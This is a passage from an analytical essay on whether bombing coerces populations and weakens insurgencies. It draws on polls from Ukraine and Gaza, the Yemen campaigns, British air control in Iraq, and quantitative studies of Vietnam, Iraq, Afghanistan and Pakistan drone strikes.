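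The timing suggests military setbacks mattered more than bombing. Exhaustion is harder to rule out because it built up over the same years. But if exhaustion were the main cause, opinion should have kept softening through 2025, unless the people most likely to tire had already tired.

Willingness to give up land varied little between Ukraine's regions, although some had suffered far more from the war than others. When 32 percent of Ukrainians were ready to make such concessions, the share ranged from 30 percent in the centre to 36 percent in the south, according to Bukvy's *New poll reveals 32% of Ukrainians "open to territorial concessions for peace"*.

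Wartime polls probably overstate unity. Russia Matters notes that many sceptics have left Ukraine, that nobody can poll the occupied areas, and that a patriotic atmosphere encourages Ukrainians to give approved answers. It adds that survey experiments suggest this pressure is probably not very large. A steady bias would not explain the change over time, though continuing emigration could hide some of that change.

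### The "At Any Cost" experiment

In July 2022, Dill, Howlett and Müller-Crepon (2024) tried to measure how much suffering Ukrainians would accept to keep land, which an ordinary poll cannot show. In the conjoint experiment reported in *At any cost*, they asked 1,160 Ukrainians to choose between pairs of strategies for the war. Each strategy came with a number of military deaths, a number of civilian deaths, a risk of a Russian nuclear strike, and an outcome for Ukraine's territory and government. These features varied randomly and independently, so the researchers could estimate how much each one affected people's choices.

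Dill, Howlett and Müller-Crepon repeated the experiment with 2,580 people between December 2024 and January 2025. Half saw the original figures, which covered three months. For the other half, the researchers extended the period to a year and raised the highest figures to 160,000 military deaths and a 45 percent risk of a nuclear strike. The results hardly differed between the two groups (*Do Ukrainians still prefer self-defense against Russia at any cost?*, 2026).

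| | July 2022 | December 2024 to January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the chance of choosing a strategy if it gave up Crimea, Donetsk and Luhansk | −20 points | −12 points |
| Change if it left a Russian-controlled government in Kyiv | −36 points | −31 points |
| Rejected a Russian-controlled government whenever they had the choice | 79% | 76–77% |
| With that outcome excluded, chose full territorial integrity whatever the cost | 72% | 65% |

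People considered deaths and nuclear risk when both strategies led to the same political outcome, but when the outcomes differed, they mostly chose the better one and gave much less weight to the deaths and risk. This counts against punishment as a strategy, because punishment relies on people weighing the harm against what they are fighting for.

Resistance to giving up territory had weakened by 2025, but Dill and colleagues found no link between how heavily a place had been shelled and how much opinion there had changed. They interviewed different people each time, so some individuals could have hardened while others softened, cancelling each other out. In both rounds, the people most affected by the war were less opposed to concessions than everyone else. University of Colorado Boulder (2022) similarly reported that people who had fled their homes were the most likely to want an immediate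 ceasefire. So the war may well weaken the resolve of the people it hurts directly, even though strikes on a town do not visibly change average opinion there.

"At any cost" still overstates the results. Respondents chose strategies on a tablet without suffering the losses that would follow, and the experiment did not cover living without heat or light.

### Opinion during the blackouts

In October 2026 KIIS asked 828 people what Ukraine should do if Russia tried to leave them without power, heat and sewerage that winter. 76 percent said it should keep fighting, and 15 percent would accept any Russian demands, even if that looked like capitulation (Hrushetskyi, 2026, *Російські удари по Україні, українські удари по російських НПЗ та довіра Президенту*). In the east, 58 percent wanted to keep fighting, down from 68 percent in August and September, but the regional samples are small and the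 drop is within the margin of error.

Answers to another KIIS question suggest that cold and darkness may have some effect. KIIS asked whether Ukraine should hand over the rest of the Donbas, the eastern region that Russia most wants, in return for Western security guarantees. During the blackouts of late January 2026, 52 percent found this completely unacceptable and 40 percent were ready to accept it (Kravtsev, in *Скільки українців допускають здачу Донбасу*). By early March, 62 percent rejected it and 33 percent accepted it (*62% of Ukrainians oppose giving up Donbas in exchange for security guarantees*).

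That rise could reflect relief at the end of the cold. But *Most Ukrainians reject giving up Donetsk Oblast to Russia*, from Euromaidan Press, reported that opposition fell back to 57 percent later in the spring, so the figures can move this much without a change in the weather. Kyiv also doesn't fit this explanation well. It had some of the worst blackouts in January, but only 31 percent of its residents were ready to accept the exchange, a smaller share than in the country as a whole.

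After a wave of ballistic missile attacks on Kyiv in the summer, the share of residents ready to accept territorial concessions fell from 34 to 26 percent, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Чи готовий Київ до територіальних поступок після масованих атак РФ* (2026). This is weak evidence of a rally effect because the sample was probably small. Kyiv has about a tenth of the population, so unless the Kyiv International Institute of Sociology (KIIS) interviewed extra people there, it polled about a hundred residents, and a change of eight points could easily be chance.

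Anger at Russia is easier to see. Zaikova's *Опитування* reports that 88 percent of respondents in the January poll thought Russia was attacking the energy system to force Ukraine to capitulate. The share who wanted Ukraine to hit more than just military targets in Russia had risen to 80 percent, from 52 percent in February 2023.

### Compromise without capitulation

Although 76 percent of Ukrainians would fight through a winter without power, majorities would also accept some compromises. In March 2026, 61 percent told KIIS they would vote for a deal that gave up all of the Donbas in return for EU membership, security guarantees and other benefits (bne IntelliNews' *Majority of Ukrainians back peace deal with territorial concessions if framed positively* (2026)). That same month, 62 percent rejected handing over the region for security guarantees alone. In the summer, 59 percent would have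 accepted a freeze along the front line if it came with Western money and weapons (Pressorg24's *Более 60% украинцев против передачи Донбасса россии в обмен на безопасность* (2026)).

Other pollsters have found more softening than KIIS. In an online poll in October 2026, 45 percent supported giving up Ukrainian-held land for a truce and 45 percent opposed it, down from 49.5 percent opposed in September (Slovo i Dilo's *Каждый пятый респондент теперь считает выход с территорий приемлемой ценой немедленного мира* (2026)). In a November telephone poll, 50 percent put peace above any victory, while 40 percent put victory first (h.ua's *72% українців хочуть референдум щодо можливих територіальних поступок* (2026)).

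The Ukrainian government has also softened its position. In late 2022 Zelensky demanded that Russia withdraw from all Ukrainian territory, but at talks in Abu Dhabi in November 2026 Ukraine proposed a truce along the current front line. It made that concession mainly because it has been unable to drive out Russia's army. Ukraine still refuses to hand over the part of the Donbas that it holds. One likely reason is that most Ukrainians do not think they are losing. In the summer poll, 77 percent thought that Russia was advancing only slowly, with heavy losses, and that Ukraine could keep resisting effectively.

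Little is known about how Ukrainian strikes affect Russian opinion. The strikes have done enough damage for Russia's energy ministry to prepare mobile generators and stockpile equipment in case plants fail, as *Russia calls its power grid stable but prepares for plant failures* (Stanovych, 2026) reported in December. In August 2025 the Levada Center, an independent Russian pollster, found that 66 percent wanted peace talks, a record at the time, but more than three-quarters still supported the army's actions. The poll doesn't show whether the strikes influenced either result, and Russians have reason to fear answering honestly.

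### Deaths and destruction in Gaza

On 7 October 2023 Hamas, the Islamist movement that governed Gaza, led an attack on Israel in which gunmen killed about 1,200 people and took 251 hostages. Israel responded with air strikes, a ground invasion and tight limits on food and fuel. The war is therefore a test of extreme military pressure rather than of bombing alone.

Gaza's health ministry, which Hamas runs, had counted more than 67,000 dead by the ceasefire of 10 October 2025. The count, which includes both fighters and civilians, had passed 70,000 by the end of November as people recovered bodies and Israel continued its strikes. In January 2026 Israeli newspapers reported that the army accepted a total of about 70,000.

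Independent research suggests that Gaza's health ministry missed many deaths. Zeina Jamaluddine and colleagues (2025) compared hospital records, an online survey and obituaries on social media. More deaths are likely to be missing from all three lists if the lists overlap less. From the overlap, they estimated 64,260 deaths from injuries by the end of June 2024, when the ministry had counted about 38,000. Michael Spagat and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,000 households and estimated 75,200 violent deaths by early January 2025, when the ministry had counted about 46,000.

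Even the ministry's death toll is about 3 percent of Gaza's pre-war population of 2.2 million, roughly three times Pape's threshold for high civilian vulnerability. The United Nations estimated from satellite images that the war had damaged about 81 percent of Gaza's buildings by October 2025. About nine in ten people had fled their homes, many several times.

### What happened to Hamas

Hamas began the war with perhaps 25,000 to 30,000 fighters. Israel killed the group's best-known leaders, including Yahya Sinwar and Mohammed Deif, who had planned the October attack. It also destroyed most of Hamas's rockets and much of its tunnel network. By early 2025 the army claimed to have killed about 20,000 fighters. But in May an Israeli military intelligence database listed only about 8,900 named fighters as dead or probably dead, *The Guardian* and *+972 Magazine* reported that August.

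Hamas replaced many of the fighters it lost. In January 2025 the American secretary of state, Antony Blinken, said it had recruited almost as many new militants as it had lost. Reuters reported a US intelligence estimate of 10,000 to 15,000 recruits. If Hamas started with 25,000 fighters, it could have had anywhere from 15,000 left (after losing 20,000 and recruiting 10,000) to 31,000 (after losing 9,000 and recruiting 15,000). We can't tell from the published figures whether the force shrank, but killing thousands of fighters did not stop people from joining. Most recruits were young and had little training, so Hamas was surely a weaker army than in 2023 even if it was no smaller.

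Bombing made governing harder for Hamas, but nobody replaced it. Its police went into hiding during the fighting, and armed gangs looted aid convoys. In March 2025 thousands of people in northern Gaza marched against the war and against Hamas, whose men beat some protesters. Within days of the ceasefire, Hamas sent armed men back into the streets, fought rival clans and shot several prisoners in public. Israel held just over half of the territory, but most Gazans lived in the rest, under Hamas.

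The American plan behind the ceasefire required Hamas to disarm and hand over the administration to a committee of Palestinian technocrats. When the United States announced the committee in January 2026, Hamas said it was ready to hand over civil government but had still not agreed to give up its weapons. Its position was more like that of a defeated government than a defeated army. It could surrender its ministries and still threaten people, but disarming would have left its members unable to defend themselves against Israel and their Palestinian rivals.

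### Polling in Gaza

The Palestinian Center for Policy and Survey Research (PCPSR), based in Ramallah, has polled Gazans throughout the war, repeatedly asking whether Hamas was right to launch the October attack.

| PCPSR poll | Gaza: right decision | West Bank: right decision |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 57% | 82% |
| March 2024 | 71% | 71% |
| June 2024 | 57% | 73% |
| September 2024 | 39% | 64% |
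| May 2025 | 37% | 59% |
| October 2025 | 44% | 59% |

Approval fell more sharply in Gaza, where people bore most of the consequences, and recovered a little once the ceasefire began. This resembles wartime Germany, where people in bombed towns had less confidence in their leaders. The early rally was mostly in the West Bank, where support for Hamas as a party rose from 12 to 44 percent between September and December 2023. In Gaza it rose only from 38 to 42 percent.

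Hamas kept its support in Gaza even as faith in the attack fell. About 41 percent of Gazans supported Hamas in October 2025, slightly more than before the war, and about 55 percent opposed disarming it. Some of those opposed may simply have preferred armed Hamas men to gangs or Israeli soldiers.

These figures are less reliable than those from ordinary polls. PCPSR's staff interviewed people face to face in shelters and tents but could not work where there was fighting. Respondents had to tell a stranger what they thought of an armed group that might be listening. In August 2024 the Israeli army published documents and said they proved that Hamas had falsified the March results to hide much lower support. PCPSR reviewed its data and said it found no evidence of tampering. The March figure for Gaza looks odd beside those before and after it, but leaving it out does not change the downward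 trend.

### Did military pressure win concessions from Hamas?

Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, argued throughout the war that military pressure would bring the hostages home. The first truce, in November 2023, freed 105 of them about four weeks after the ground invasion began. In October 2025, with Israeli troops advancing into Gaza City, Hamas released all 20 living hostages at once. It had long insisted that Israel first agree to end the war and withdraw completely, so it made a real concession by giving up the hostages, its best bargaining chip, while Israeli troops still held half of Gaza.

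Pressure may be what makes negotiations succeed, so Netanyahu could be right even though soldiers rescued only eight hostages alive and about 160 came home through negotiations or unilateral releases. Critics often cite those numbers, but a better objection is that Hamas also got something for the hostages. Israel freed almost 2,000 Palestinian prisoners and stopped its offensive. Qatar, Egypt and Turkey pressed Hamas to accept, and President Trump pressed Israel. Hamas also received assurances that the war would not resume, and earlier proposals had not offered convincing ones. The pressure and the assurances came together, as they did for Milosevic in 1999, so it is hard to give either one all the credit.

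Pape argued against Israel's strategy in his June 2024 essay *Hamas Is Winning*. He wrote that a group like Hamas gets its strength from its ability to recruit, which depends on sympathy from the people around it, and that Israel's attacks were increasing that sympathy. By his count, Hamas still had about 15,000 fighters, ten times as many as had carried out the October 2023 attack. He was right that Israel could not destroy Hamas by killing its members. But PCPSR's later polls do not support the idea that the attacks kept increasing Gazans' sympathy, and "winning" does not accurately describe a group that had lost its leaders, most of its rockets and control of half its territory.

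Mueller's advice to list the demands one by one is useful for Gaza. Israel recovered the living hostages. Hamas offered to give up civil government but kept its weapons, and the organisation survived each concession it made.

### Three campaigns in Yemen

The Houthis, an Iranian-backed armed movement from northern Yemen, seized the capital, Sanaa, in 2014. In March 2015 a Saudi-led coalition began bombing them to restore the government the Houthis had driven out. Saudi officers hoped to finish within weeks. By the truce of April 2022, the Yemen Data Project, a monitoring group, had counted more than 25,000 air raids and almost 9,000 civilian deaths from them. The United Nations Development Programme estimated that the war had caused 377,000 deaths by the end of 2021, about 60 percent of them from hunger, disease and other indirect causes. The Houthis still held Sanaa and the areas where most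 Yemenis lived.

The coalition had troops on the ground in the places where it did succeed. Yemeni fighters and forces from the United Arab Emirates retook the southern port of Aden in July 2015. In 2018 similar forces reached the edge of Hodeidah, the port that received most of the north's food. That December the Houthis agreed to withdraw from Hodeidah, but they carried out the agreement only in part, after the threat to the city had eased.

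By 2022 the Houthis could also hurt Saudi Arabia, firing missiles and drones at its airports and oil plants. That January, coalition-backed troops pushed the Houthis back in two provinces, so both sides had reason to stop fighting. The truce that Saudi Arabia accepted later that year left the Houthis in power.

From 15 March to 6 May 2025 the United States bombed the Houthis with the narrower aim of stopping their attacks on ships in the Red Sea, which they had begun in late 2023 in support of the Palestinians. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets and spent over a billion dollars. Monitoring groups counted more than 220 civilian deaths. Oman then mediated a deal under which the Houthis would leave American ships alone and the United States would stop bombing. Trump said the Houthis had "capitulated".

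That was partly true. The Houthis made a promise they had not made before, and the United States had far less invested in Yemen than Saudi Arabia did. But the deal did not cover Israel or other countries' ships, and in July 2025 the Houthis sank two cargo vessels in a week. In August an Israeli strike killed their prime minister and several other ministers, but they kept firing at Israel. They paused their attacks only after the Gaza ceasefire in October, which suggests that they cared more about their stated cause, or at least about appearing to, than about the damage from the air.

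Fighting resumed in July 2026, so neither the truce of 2022 nor the American deal had settled the conflict.

### What the three targets had in common

The attackers made demands that their targets saw as threats to their survival. Ukrainians saw a Russian-controlled government as intolerable, Hamas feared destruction if it disarmed, and the Houthis would have lost the capital and perhaps their lives. Under Pape's rule, such stakes make the benefit of resisting very large. All three also kept enough fighters to defend themselves and, in Gaza and Yemen, to suppress opponents. Their situations were otherwise very different.

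| | Ukraine | Gaza | Houthi-held Yemen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside support | Western weapons and money, and electricity from neighbouring countries | Very little after October 2023, because Israel controlled what entered | Smuggled Iranian weapons and parts |
| Room to flee | About six million refugees abroad, though most men of military age cannot leave | Almost none outside the territory | Large areas inside the country, but few ways out |
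| Ground threat | A Russian army that advances slowly | An Israeli army that took more than half the territory | Yemeni and Emirati forces until 2022, no American troops in 2025 |
| Main concession | Offered a truce on the current front line | Freed the hostages | Promised to spare American ships |

Outside support helps explain why Ukraine could keep repairing its grid and rebuilding its army, but Hamas held out for two years with hardly any. Whether people can escape does not predict the outcome either. People who leave suffer less, and their departure may reduce the pressure for peace at home. If so, trapped and desperate people in Gaza should have forced their rulers to give in. Some did protest, but they were unarmed against an armed Hamas.

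Concessions in these wars coincided most closely with military pressure on the ground. Ukraine moved towards a truce after failing to recover land, the Houthis promised to leave Hodeidah when an army was at the city's edge, and Hamas freed the last living hostages during a ground offensive. The American deal in Yemen is the exception, and the United States obtained it by asking for little. The effects of occupation and civilian suffering cannot be separated in Gaza because both were extreme. They are easier to separate in Ukraine, where public opinion on territory shifted with the army's successes and failures but barely changed during the first winter without reliable power.

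## Does bombing villages weaken an insurgency?

Governments have also bombed people they already claimed to rule. The attacker then wants thousands of villages to obey, and there may be no enemy government to sign a surrender. Britain tried this in Iraq in the 1920s, under a system its officers called air control.

### British air control in Iraq

Britain spent about £40 million and brought in reinforcements from India to put down a revolt in Iraq in 1920. Winston Churchill, then colonial secretary, wanted a cheaper garrison. In October 1922 the Royal Air Force took command of all British forces in the country, with eight squadrons. When a tribe withheld taxes or sheltered a rebel, officers sent it a demand and a warning, then bombed its houses and animals until its leaders complied.

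Air control helped cut Britain's yearly military spending in Iraq from over £20 million to a few million within about five years, though some of the saving would have come anyway once the revolt was over. The monarchy Britain had installed survived, and Britain kept its air bases in Iraq after the country became independent in 1932.

But the air force also used armoured cars and several thousand locally recruited soldiers, and it posted intelligence officers among the tribes to find out who had done what. In 1923 and 1924 it repeatedly bombed Sulaymaniyah, the base of the Kurdish leader Sheikh Mahmud. He kept leaving and returning until Iraqi troops occupied the town, and he held out in the hills, on and off, until 1931. Corum argues in *The Myth of Air Control* (2000) that the air force oversold its results and that the larger operations relied on ground troops. Lionel Charlton, the air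 force's senior staff officer in Iraq, resigned his post after seeing bombed villagers in a hospital.

Air control was suited to tribes whose sheikh could collect a fine or call off a raid. A tribe like the Quteibi in Aden could comply as a group and expect the bombing to stop. Villagers have a much harder time complying if the rebels among them are armed and hidden and take orders from somewhere else.

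### Kalyvas on control and informers

The political scientist Stathis Kalyvas explained in *The Logic of Violence in Civil War* (2006) that an army strong enough to kill rebels still has to find out who they are, because they wear no uniform and live among civilians. The neighbours usually know, but informers risk being killed by the rebels, so most people will talk only where soldiers or police can protect them every night.

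A government gets better information where it already has more control. Where it is strong, it can collect names and arrest or kill particular people. In a rebel stronghold, nobody dares to inform, so the government can use only methods that need no names, such as burning houses or bombing. Its violence is therefore least selective where it most needs to change people's behaviour. Bombing counts as indiscriminate even when the pilot wants to kill only one rebel commander, if the bomb will also hit anyone nearby.

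Kalyvas also predicted little selective violence in areas that neither side dominates, because people there fear retaliation from both sides and keep quiet. He found roughly this pattern in villages of the Argolid, a region of southern Greece, during the civil conflict of 1943–44.

### How bombing changes a villager's incentives

Suppose a village has 1,000 people, 200 of whom help the rebels. The numbers below are invented.

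| Method | Helpers killed | Others killed | Total deaths | Extra risk from helping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bombing | 2% (4) | 2% (16) | 20 | 0 points |
| Selective killing, with good information | 10% (20) | 0.5% (4) | 24 | 9.5 points |
| Killing from a list that is only half right | 6% (12) | 1.5% (12) | 24 | 4.5 points |
| Bombing, when rebels warn and shelter their helpers | 1% (2) | 2.25% (18) | 20 | −1.25 points |

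Bombing gives villagers no reason to stop helping the insurgents, because their risk of death is 2 percent whether they help or not. If bombing killed 20 percent of the village, helping would still make no difference to a villager's risk. Selective killing takes about as many lives as bombing at 2 percent, but villagers who stop helping cut their risk of death from 10 percent to 0.5 percent.

In symbols, fear makes a villager stop helping when

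(p₁ − p₀)·L > V

p₁ is a villager's chance of being killed if they help the rebels, p₀ is their chance if they do not, L is the value they put on staying alive, and V is the value of whatever helping brings, such as money, protection or the satisfaction of serving a cause. If L is 100 and V is 5, good information is enough to stop people from helping, but the half-accurate list is not. In the last row, joining the rebels is safer than staying out, so even someone who does not care about their cause has a reason to join.

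The example assumes that each villager decides alone. Bombing can give a whole village a reason to change sides if the attacker hits only villages that shelter rebels. The Americans made this threat openly in Vietnam, using leaflets that showed a ruined village and warned that villages supporting the rebels would look the same. But in this application of Douhet's theory to a village, a villager who privately agrees to the terms is in as much danger as before unless the others agree too and together they can make the rebels leave.

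### Ten thousand hamlets in South Vietnam

Kalyvas admitted that his doubts about indiscriminate violence did not rest on systematic research. American archives from the Vietnam War later allowed a much better test. The communist rebels in South Vietnam, whom the Americans called the Viet Cong, controlled part of the countryside. American officers rated rebel control of each hamlet, and pilots reported where they dropped their bombs.

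Kocher, Pepinsky and Kalyvas, in *Aerial Bombing and Counterinsurgency in the Vietnam War* (2011), combined these records for more than 10,000 hamlets between July and December 1969. They counted a hamlet as bombed if at least one air attack was aimed within two kilometres of its centre. Among hamlets with the same rating in July, they then compared those bombed in September with those that were not. The table shows how many had at least partly changed hands by December.

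| Control in July | Moved towards the government: not bombed | Moved towards the government: bombed | Moved towards the Viet Cong: not bombed | Moved towards the Viet Cong: bombed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly government | 12% | 1% | 25% | 36% |
| Contested | 29% | 23% | 17% | 21% |
| Mostly Viet Cong | 50% | 39% | 3% | 4% |
| Fully Viet Cong | 49% | 26% | – | – |

The government did worse in bombed hamlets in every row. A further group, fully under government control, included only ten bombed hamlets. The government was gaining ground overall in these months, and bombing seems mainly to have slowed its recovery. Only ten bombed hamlets became new Viet Cong strongholds.

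The Americans may have bombed the places where they expected trouble. Aircraft struck fully Viet Cong hamlets about ten times as often as fully government ones, so even within one row, the bombed hamlets may have been harder to bring under government control. Kocher and colleagues still found the same pattern after accounting for who controlled the surrounding district, terrain, wealth, population and distance from the border. In their estimates, ten air attacks rather than none made a fully Viet Cong hamlet about 12 percentage points more likely to stay that way. They got a similar result when they paired bombed hamlets with similar unbombed ones.

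The study also tries to isolate the effect of bombing by using control in July and August to predict bombing in September. This is its weakest part. The method assumes that, once the September rating is taken into account, earlier control affected control in December only through bombing, but a single rating is unlikely to capture everything about a hamlet's history. The results are also too large to believe. In one version, being bombed moves a hamlet by 9.2 points on a scale from 1 to 5. The method passes the usual statistical checks, but that does not help much because the main check compares the July and August ratings with each other, and both could be wrong in the same way.

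The study had no direct measure of ground troops' activity either. If soldiers attacked at the same time as the aircraft, the soldiers may have caused some of the damage to the government's position. Kocher and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain the result but could not rule it out from the data.

### The score that helped choose targets

Dell and Querubin (2017), in *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention*, found a better basis for comparison in how the Americans picked targets. From 1970 to 1972, planners considered each hamlet's security score, among other factors, when allocating air strikes. A mainframe computer calculated the score from American advisers' answers to 169 questions about local security, politics and the economy.

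The computer began by treating a hamlet as equally likely to belong to any of five classes, from A (very secure) to E (very insecure). After each answer it revised those probabilities using Bayes's rule:

P(class | answer) = P(answer | class) · P(class) / P(answer)

Suppose an adviser reports seeing no armed rebels that month, and that the chance of such a report is 0.9 in an A hamlet, 0.7 in a B, 0.4 in a C, 0.2 in a D and 0.05 in an E. The probability that the hamlet is an A rises from 0.2 to 0.4, while the probability that it is an E falls to about 0.02. The computer then scored the classes from five points for an A down to one for an E, and took the average weighted by the new probabilities. In this example the average is 3.98, which rounds to 4, or a B.

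It did this for 19 separate topics, rounded each result to a whole number, and combined the rounded numbers two or three at a time until one grade was left, which was all that planners saw. When it combined two numbers, it averaged them and rounded down. A hamlet with 4.70 on one topic and 4.49 on another therefore got a 5 and a 4, which combined to a B, while a hamlet with 4.70 and 4.50 got two 5s, which combined to an A.

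The system's details were fairly arbitrary. Its designers asked officers in the field to guess the probabilities, got widely differing answers, threw out the extreme ones and averaged the rest. Hamlets just on either side of a threshold were therefore much alike, but the lower-scoring ones were bombed more. The share of months in the next quarter when strikes or shelling hit near their homes was 5.4 percentage points higher, compared with an average of 28 percent.

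Several checks support treating this difference as close to random. The two groups had similar levels of bombing and Viet Cong activity beforehand. In a 1969 trial, the computer produced scores that planners did not receive, and those scores had no effect on bombing. The score also did not affect where ground troops went in the following quarter, which addresses the main gap in the earlier study.

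### What the extra bombing did

Dell and Querubin used the differences at the thresholds to estimate the effect of the average amount of bombing, compared with none, between a hamlet's first score near a threshold and the American withdrawal.

| Outcome | Average | Estimated change |
|---|---|---|
| The village had an active Viet Cong guerrilla squad | 38% | +27 points |
| The Viet Cong's political organisation was active | 25% | +25 points |
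| The Viet Cong attacked local forces, officials or civilians that month | 16% | +9 points |
| The village government regularly collected taxes | 70% | −25 points |
| All posts on the village committee were filled | 84% | −21 points |
| Children had access to a primary school | 88% | −16 points |
| Households took part in non-communist civic groups | 29% | −13 points |

The guerrilla squads were made up of part-time fighters from the village itself, so the rise in their numbers suggests that bombing produced new local activity rather than just drawing in rebel units from elsewhere. There was little sign that bombing frightened nearby villages into abandoning the Viet Cong. If anything, rebel activity there rose slightly too.

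Bombing a hamlet also made another strike on it more likely, because the hamlet became less secure, which lowered its next score.

The direction of these effects is more certain than their size. Falling just below a threshold raised bombing over the rest of the war by only 4.4 points, so the estimates multiply the observed differences by about six. The 27-point rise in guerrilla squads could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 49 points. Most of the data also came from American advisers, who might have exaggerated success or danger. But army records show that American troops returned more often to the bombed areas, and Vietnamese interviewers found that people there felt less safe.

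The results also apply mainly to fairly secure places, since about four-fifths of the hamlets were near the line between A and B or between B and C. Where planners knew of an important target, they would have bombed it whatever the score, so those strikes do not affect the estimates. The study therefore shows that bombing based on little intelligence backfired in villages where the government had some control to lose, but it is much less informative about well-informed strikes on rebel bases.

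### The Army and the Marines

Dell and Querubin also compared hamlets on either side of the boundary between two military regions. The US Marine Corps commanded the northern region, where it put small units into villages, worked with local militias and built schools and clinics. The US Army commanded the southern region and favoured large sweeps and heavy firepower. Its preferred measures of progress included the number of enemy bodies counted and the amount of ammunition fired.

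Near the boundary, hamlets on the Marine side had much less armed Viet Cong activity, fewer attacks, and better schooling and health care. In a wider area, people in the Marine region were 16 percentage points more likely to say they liked Americans. The Viet Cong's political organisation was about equally common on both sides, so the Marines may have pushed the fighters out without breaking up the network that recruited and taxed people.

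This comparison is weaker than the one based on the score. It covers only 302 hamlets in 64 villages, and the boundary also separated provinces, which Vietnamese officials may not have governed equally well. Some estimates are suspiciously large, such as a 56-percentage-point drop in armed Viet Cong presence where the average was 32 percent. But rebel attacks before the Marines arrived were similar on both sides, as were American soldiers' scores on the military's aptitude test. The result at least makes it hard to argue that the Army failed because it used too little force.

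### Civilian deaths in Iraq and Afghanistan

American forces in Iraq after 2003 used far more accurate weapons than in Vietnam but still killed many civilians. Condra and Shapiro's *Who Takes the Blame?* (2012) compares deaths in Iraq's 104 districts with later attacks on the American-led Coalition, week by week from February 2004 to February 2009. The death records come from Iraq Body Count, a non-profit group that relies mainly on media reports.

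Attacks on the Coalition tended to rise after it killed civilians, and to fall after insurgents killed civilians while attacking Coalition or government forces. Condra and Shapiro think this happened because people punished whichever side was responsible by changing what they told the authorities. Someone angry at the insurgents might report a bomb factory, making the next attack harder, while someone angry at the Coalition might stay silent about it. The drop in attacks after insurgent killings did not appear in Sunni areas, where the insurgency was most popular.

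Some Coalition officers tried to get information through collective punishment. Near Dhuluaya, soldiers reportedly bulldozed farmers' fruit trees because, according to an officer, the farmers knew who was in the resistance and would not say. If Condra and Shapiro are right, this was likely to make people tell the soldiers less.

Their result is a pattern over time, not an experiment, so heavy fighting could have caused both civilian deaths one week and attacks the next. That would not easily explain why killings by insurgents had the opposite effect. An earlier analysis by Condra, Joseph Felter, Radha Iyengar and Shapiro, *The Effect of Civilian Casualties in Afghanistan and Iraq* (2010), found no such reaction in Iraq, so the result there seems to depend on how researchers set up the comparison.

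Researchers found that after a typical incident in which international forces killed civilians in Afghanistan, an average-sized district had about six more violent incidents over the next six weeks. The effect could last for months. In a separate survey of 204 Afghan villages, Jason Lyall, Graeme Blair and Kosuke Imai (2013) found that people harmed by international forces became more favourable to the Taliban, while people harmed by the Taliban shifted much less towards international forces. Foreign troops may therefore lose more by harming civilians than local rebels do.

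Lyall also studied air power in Afghanistan in a working paper called *Bombing to Lose?*, using American records of nearly 23,000 air strikes and "shows of force" from 2006 to 2011. In a show of force, aircraft flew low to frighten people without dropping anything. He compared each bombed place with similar unbombed places. Rebel attacks rose after air strikes and remained higher for at least 90 days.

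It made little difference whether a strike had killed civilians. Lyall concluded that the rebels attacked to show local people they were still strong. Matching cannot account for everything American commanders knew when they called in a strike, so some of the bombed places may have been about to become more violent anyway. That problem should be smaller here than in the Vietnam study that used matching, because Lyall could compare places over days and short distances.

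### Drone strikes in Pakistan

The best-known contrary evidence comes from north-west Pakistan, where American drones targeted members of al-Qaeda and the Taliban. Patrick Johnston and Anoop Sarbahi (2016), in *The Impact of US Drone Strikes on Terrorism in Pakistan*, studied the tribal areas from 2007 to 2011. In places and weeks with drone strikes, militants carried out fewer and less deadly attacks and killed fewer tribal elders. The finding on elders bears on Kalyvas's theory because rebels often kill elders to stop people cooperating with the government, so a fall in such killings may mean that the militants were losing control.

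Asfandyar Mir and Dylan Moore (2019) reached a similar conclusion about the whole drone campaign, including the effect of surveillance. In *Drones, Surveillance, and Violence*, they estimated that the campaign prevented nine to thirteen insurgent attacks a month in the area it covered. Militants who expect a missile avoid telephones, meetings and vehicles, which makes it harder to organise anything, so a group can become less effective even in weeks when no drone fires.

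Other studies of the same strikes reached different conclusions. In *The Wane of Command*, Anouk Rigterink (2021) compared groups whose leaders were killed by a drone with groups whose leaders were targeted and survived. The comparison is good because luck plays a large part in whether a missile kills its target. Groups that lost a leader carried out more attacks afterwards, 48 to 70 percent more in three of the next six months. She thinks new leaders had trouble controlling their men. Strong winds make drones harder to fly, and Rafat Mahmood and Michael Jetter used this in *Gone with the Wind* to estimate the effect of strikes. They found that strikes led to more terrorism.

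The Pakistani evidence is therefore mixed. A persistent campaign may have made it difficult for militants to operate, while the killing of a particular leader may have set off a burst of violence. Johnston and Sarbahi also note that their data could not show whether the strikes brought in recruits.

### Why the studies disagree

Whether bombing weakens an insurgency depends partly on its precision. In Vietnam, half the bombs from a common American fighter-bomber landed more than 447 feet from their target, far enough to hit neighbouring houses instead. In Pakistan, the United States could use drones to watch a man for days and then fire a small missile at his car. This is much closer to what Kalyvas calls selective violence, though by one count that Dell and Querubin cite, a quarter of those killed were civilians.

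An accurate weapon is selective only if the attacker has identified the right person. When a missile hits the wrong house, the neighbours learn that they could be killed even if they are innocent. Lyall's results also suggest that precision does not explain the whole difference, because air strikes in Afghanistan were followed by more attacks even when they killed no civilians.

The studies also cover different lengths of time. A strike that kills a bomb-maker may prevent attacks for a week, but recruiting his replacement or turning a village against the government takes longer. Johnston and Sarbahi compared weeks, while Dell and Querubin followed villages for up to three years. Both could be right if a strike disrupts rebels at first and helps them later. Timing does not explain all the differences, though, since Lyall found that attacks increased within the first three months, and Mir and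 Moore found a lasting decrease.

The choice of outcome probably matters most. The Iraq, Afghanistan and Pakistan studies mainly count attacks, while the Vietnam studies also measure control. Kocher and colleagues point out that rebels who rule a village completely have no need to attack anyone there, so a quiet village may be one that the government has lost. A rise in attacks may equally come from rebels who are losing and becoming desperate. A government that wants to rule the population learns more from who collects the taxes and runs the school than from how many bombs went off that month, and the evidence against bombing is strongest on these measures of control.

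Lyall found that random Russian shelling reduced attacks from Chechen villages. Kocher and colleagues suggest that local fighters there may have been easier for their neighbours to influence than the Viet Cong, who belonged to a party hierarchy and could call on outside help.

### Revenge, safety, services and reputation

Researchers have proposed several reasons why bombing might help rebels, and these call for different remedies. Revenge is the simplest. A Vietnamese soldier recalled volunteering to fight in the South right after an American bomb killed his fiancée in Haiphong. When the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, interviewed 2,400 Viet Cong defectors and prisoners, volunteers were more likely than forced recruits to report grievances against the government. The delayed reaction to civilian deaths in Afghanistan is also consistent with revenge, because joining a group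 and planning an attack take time.

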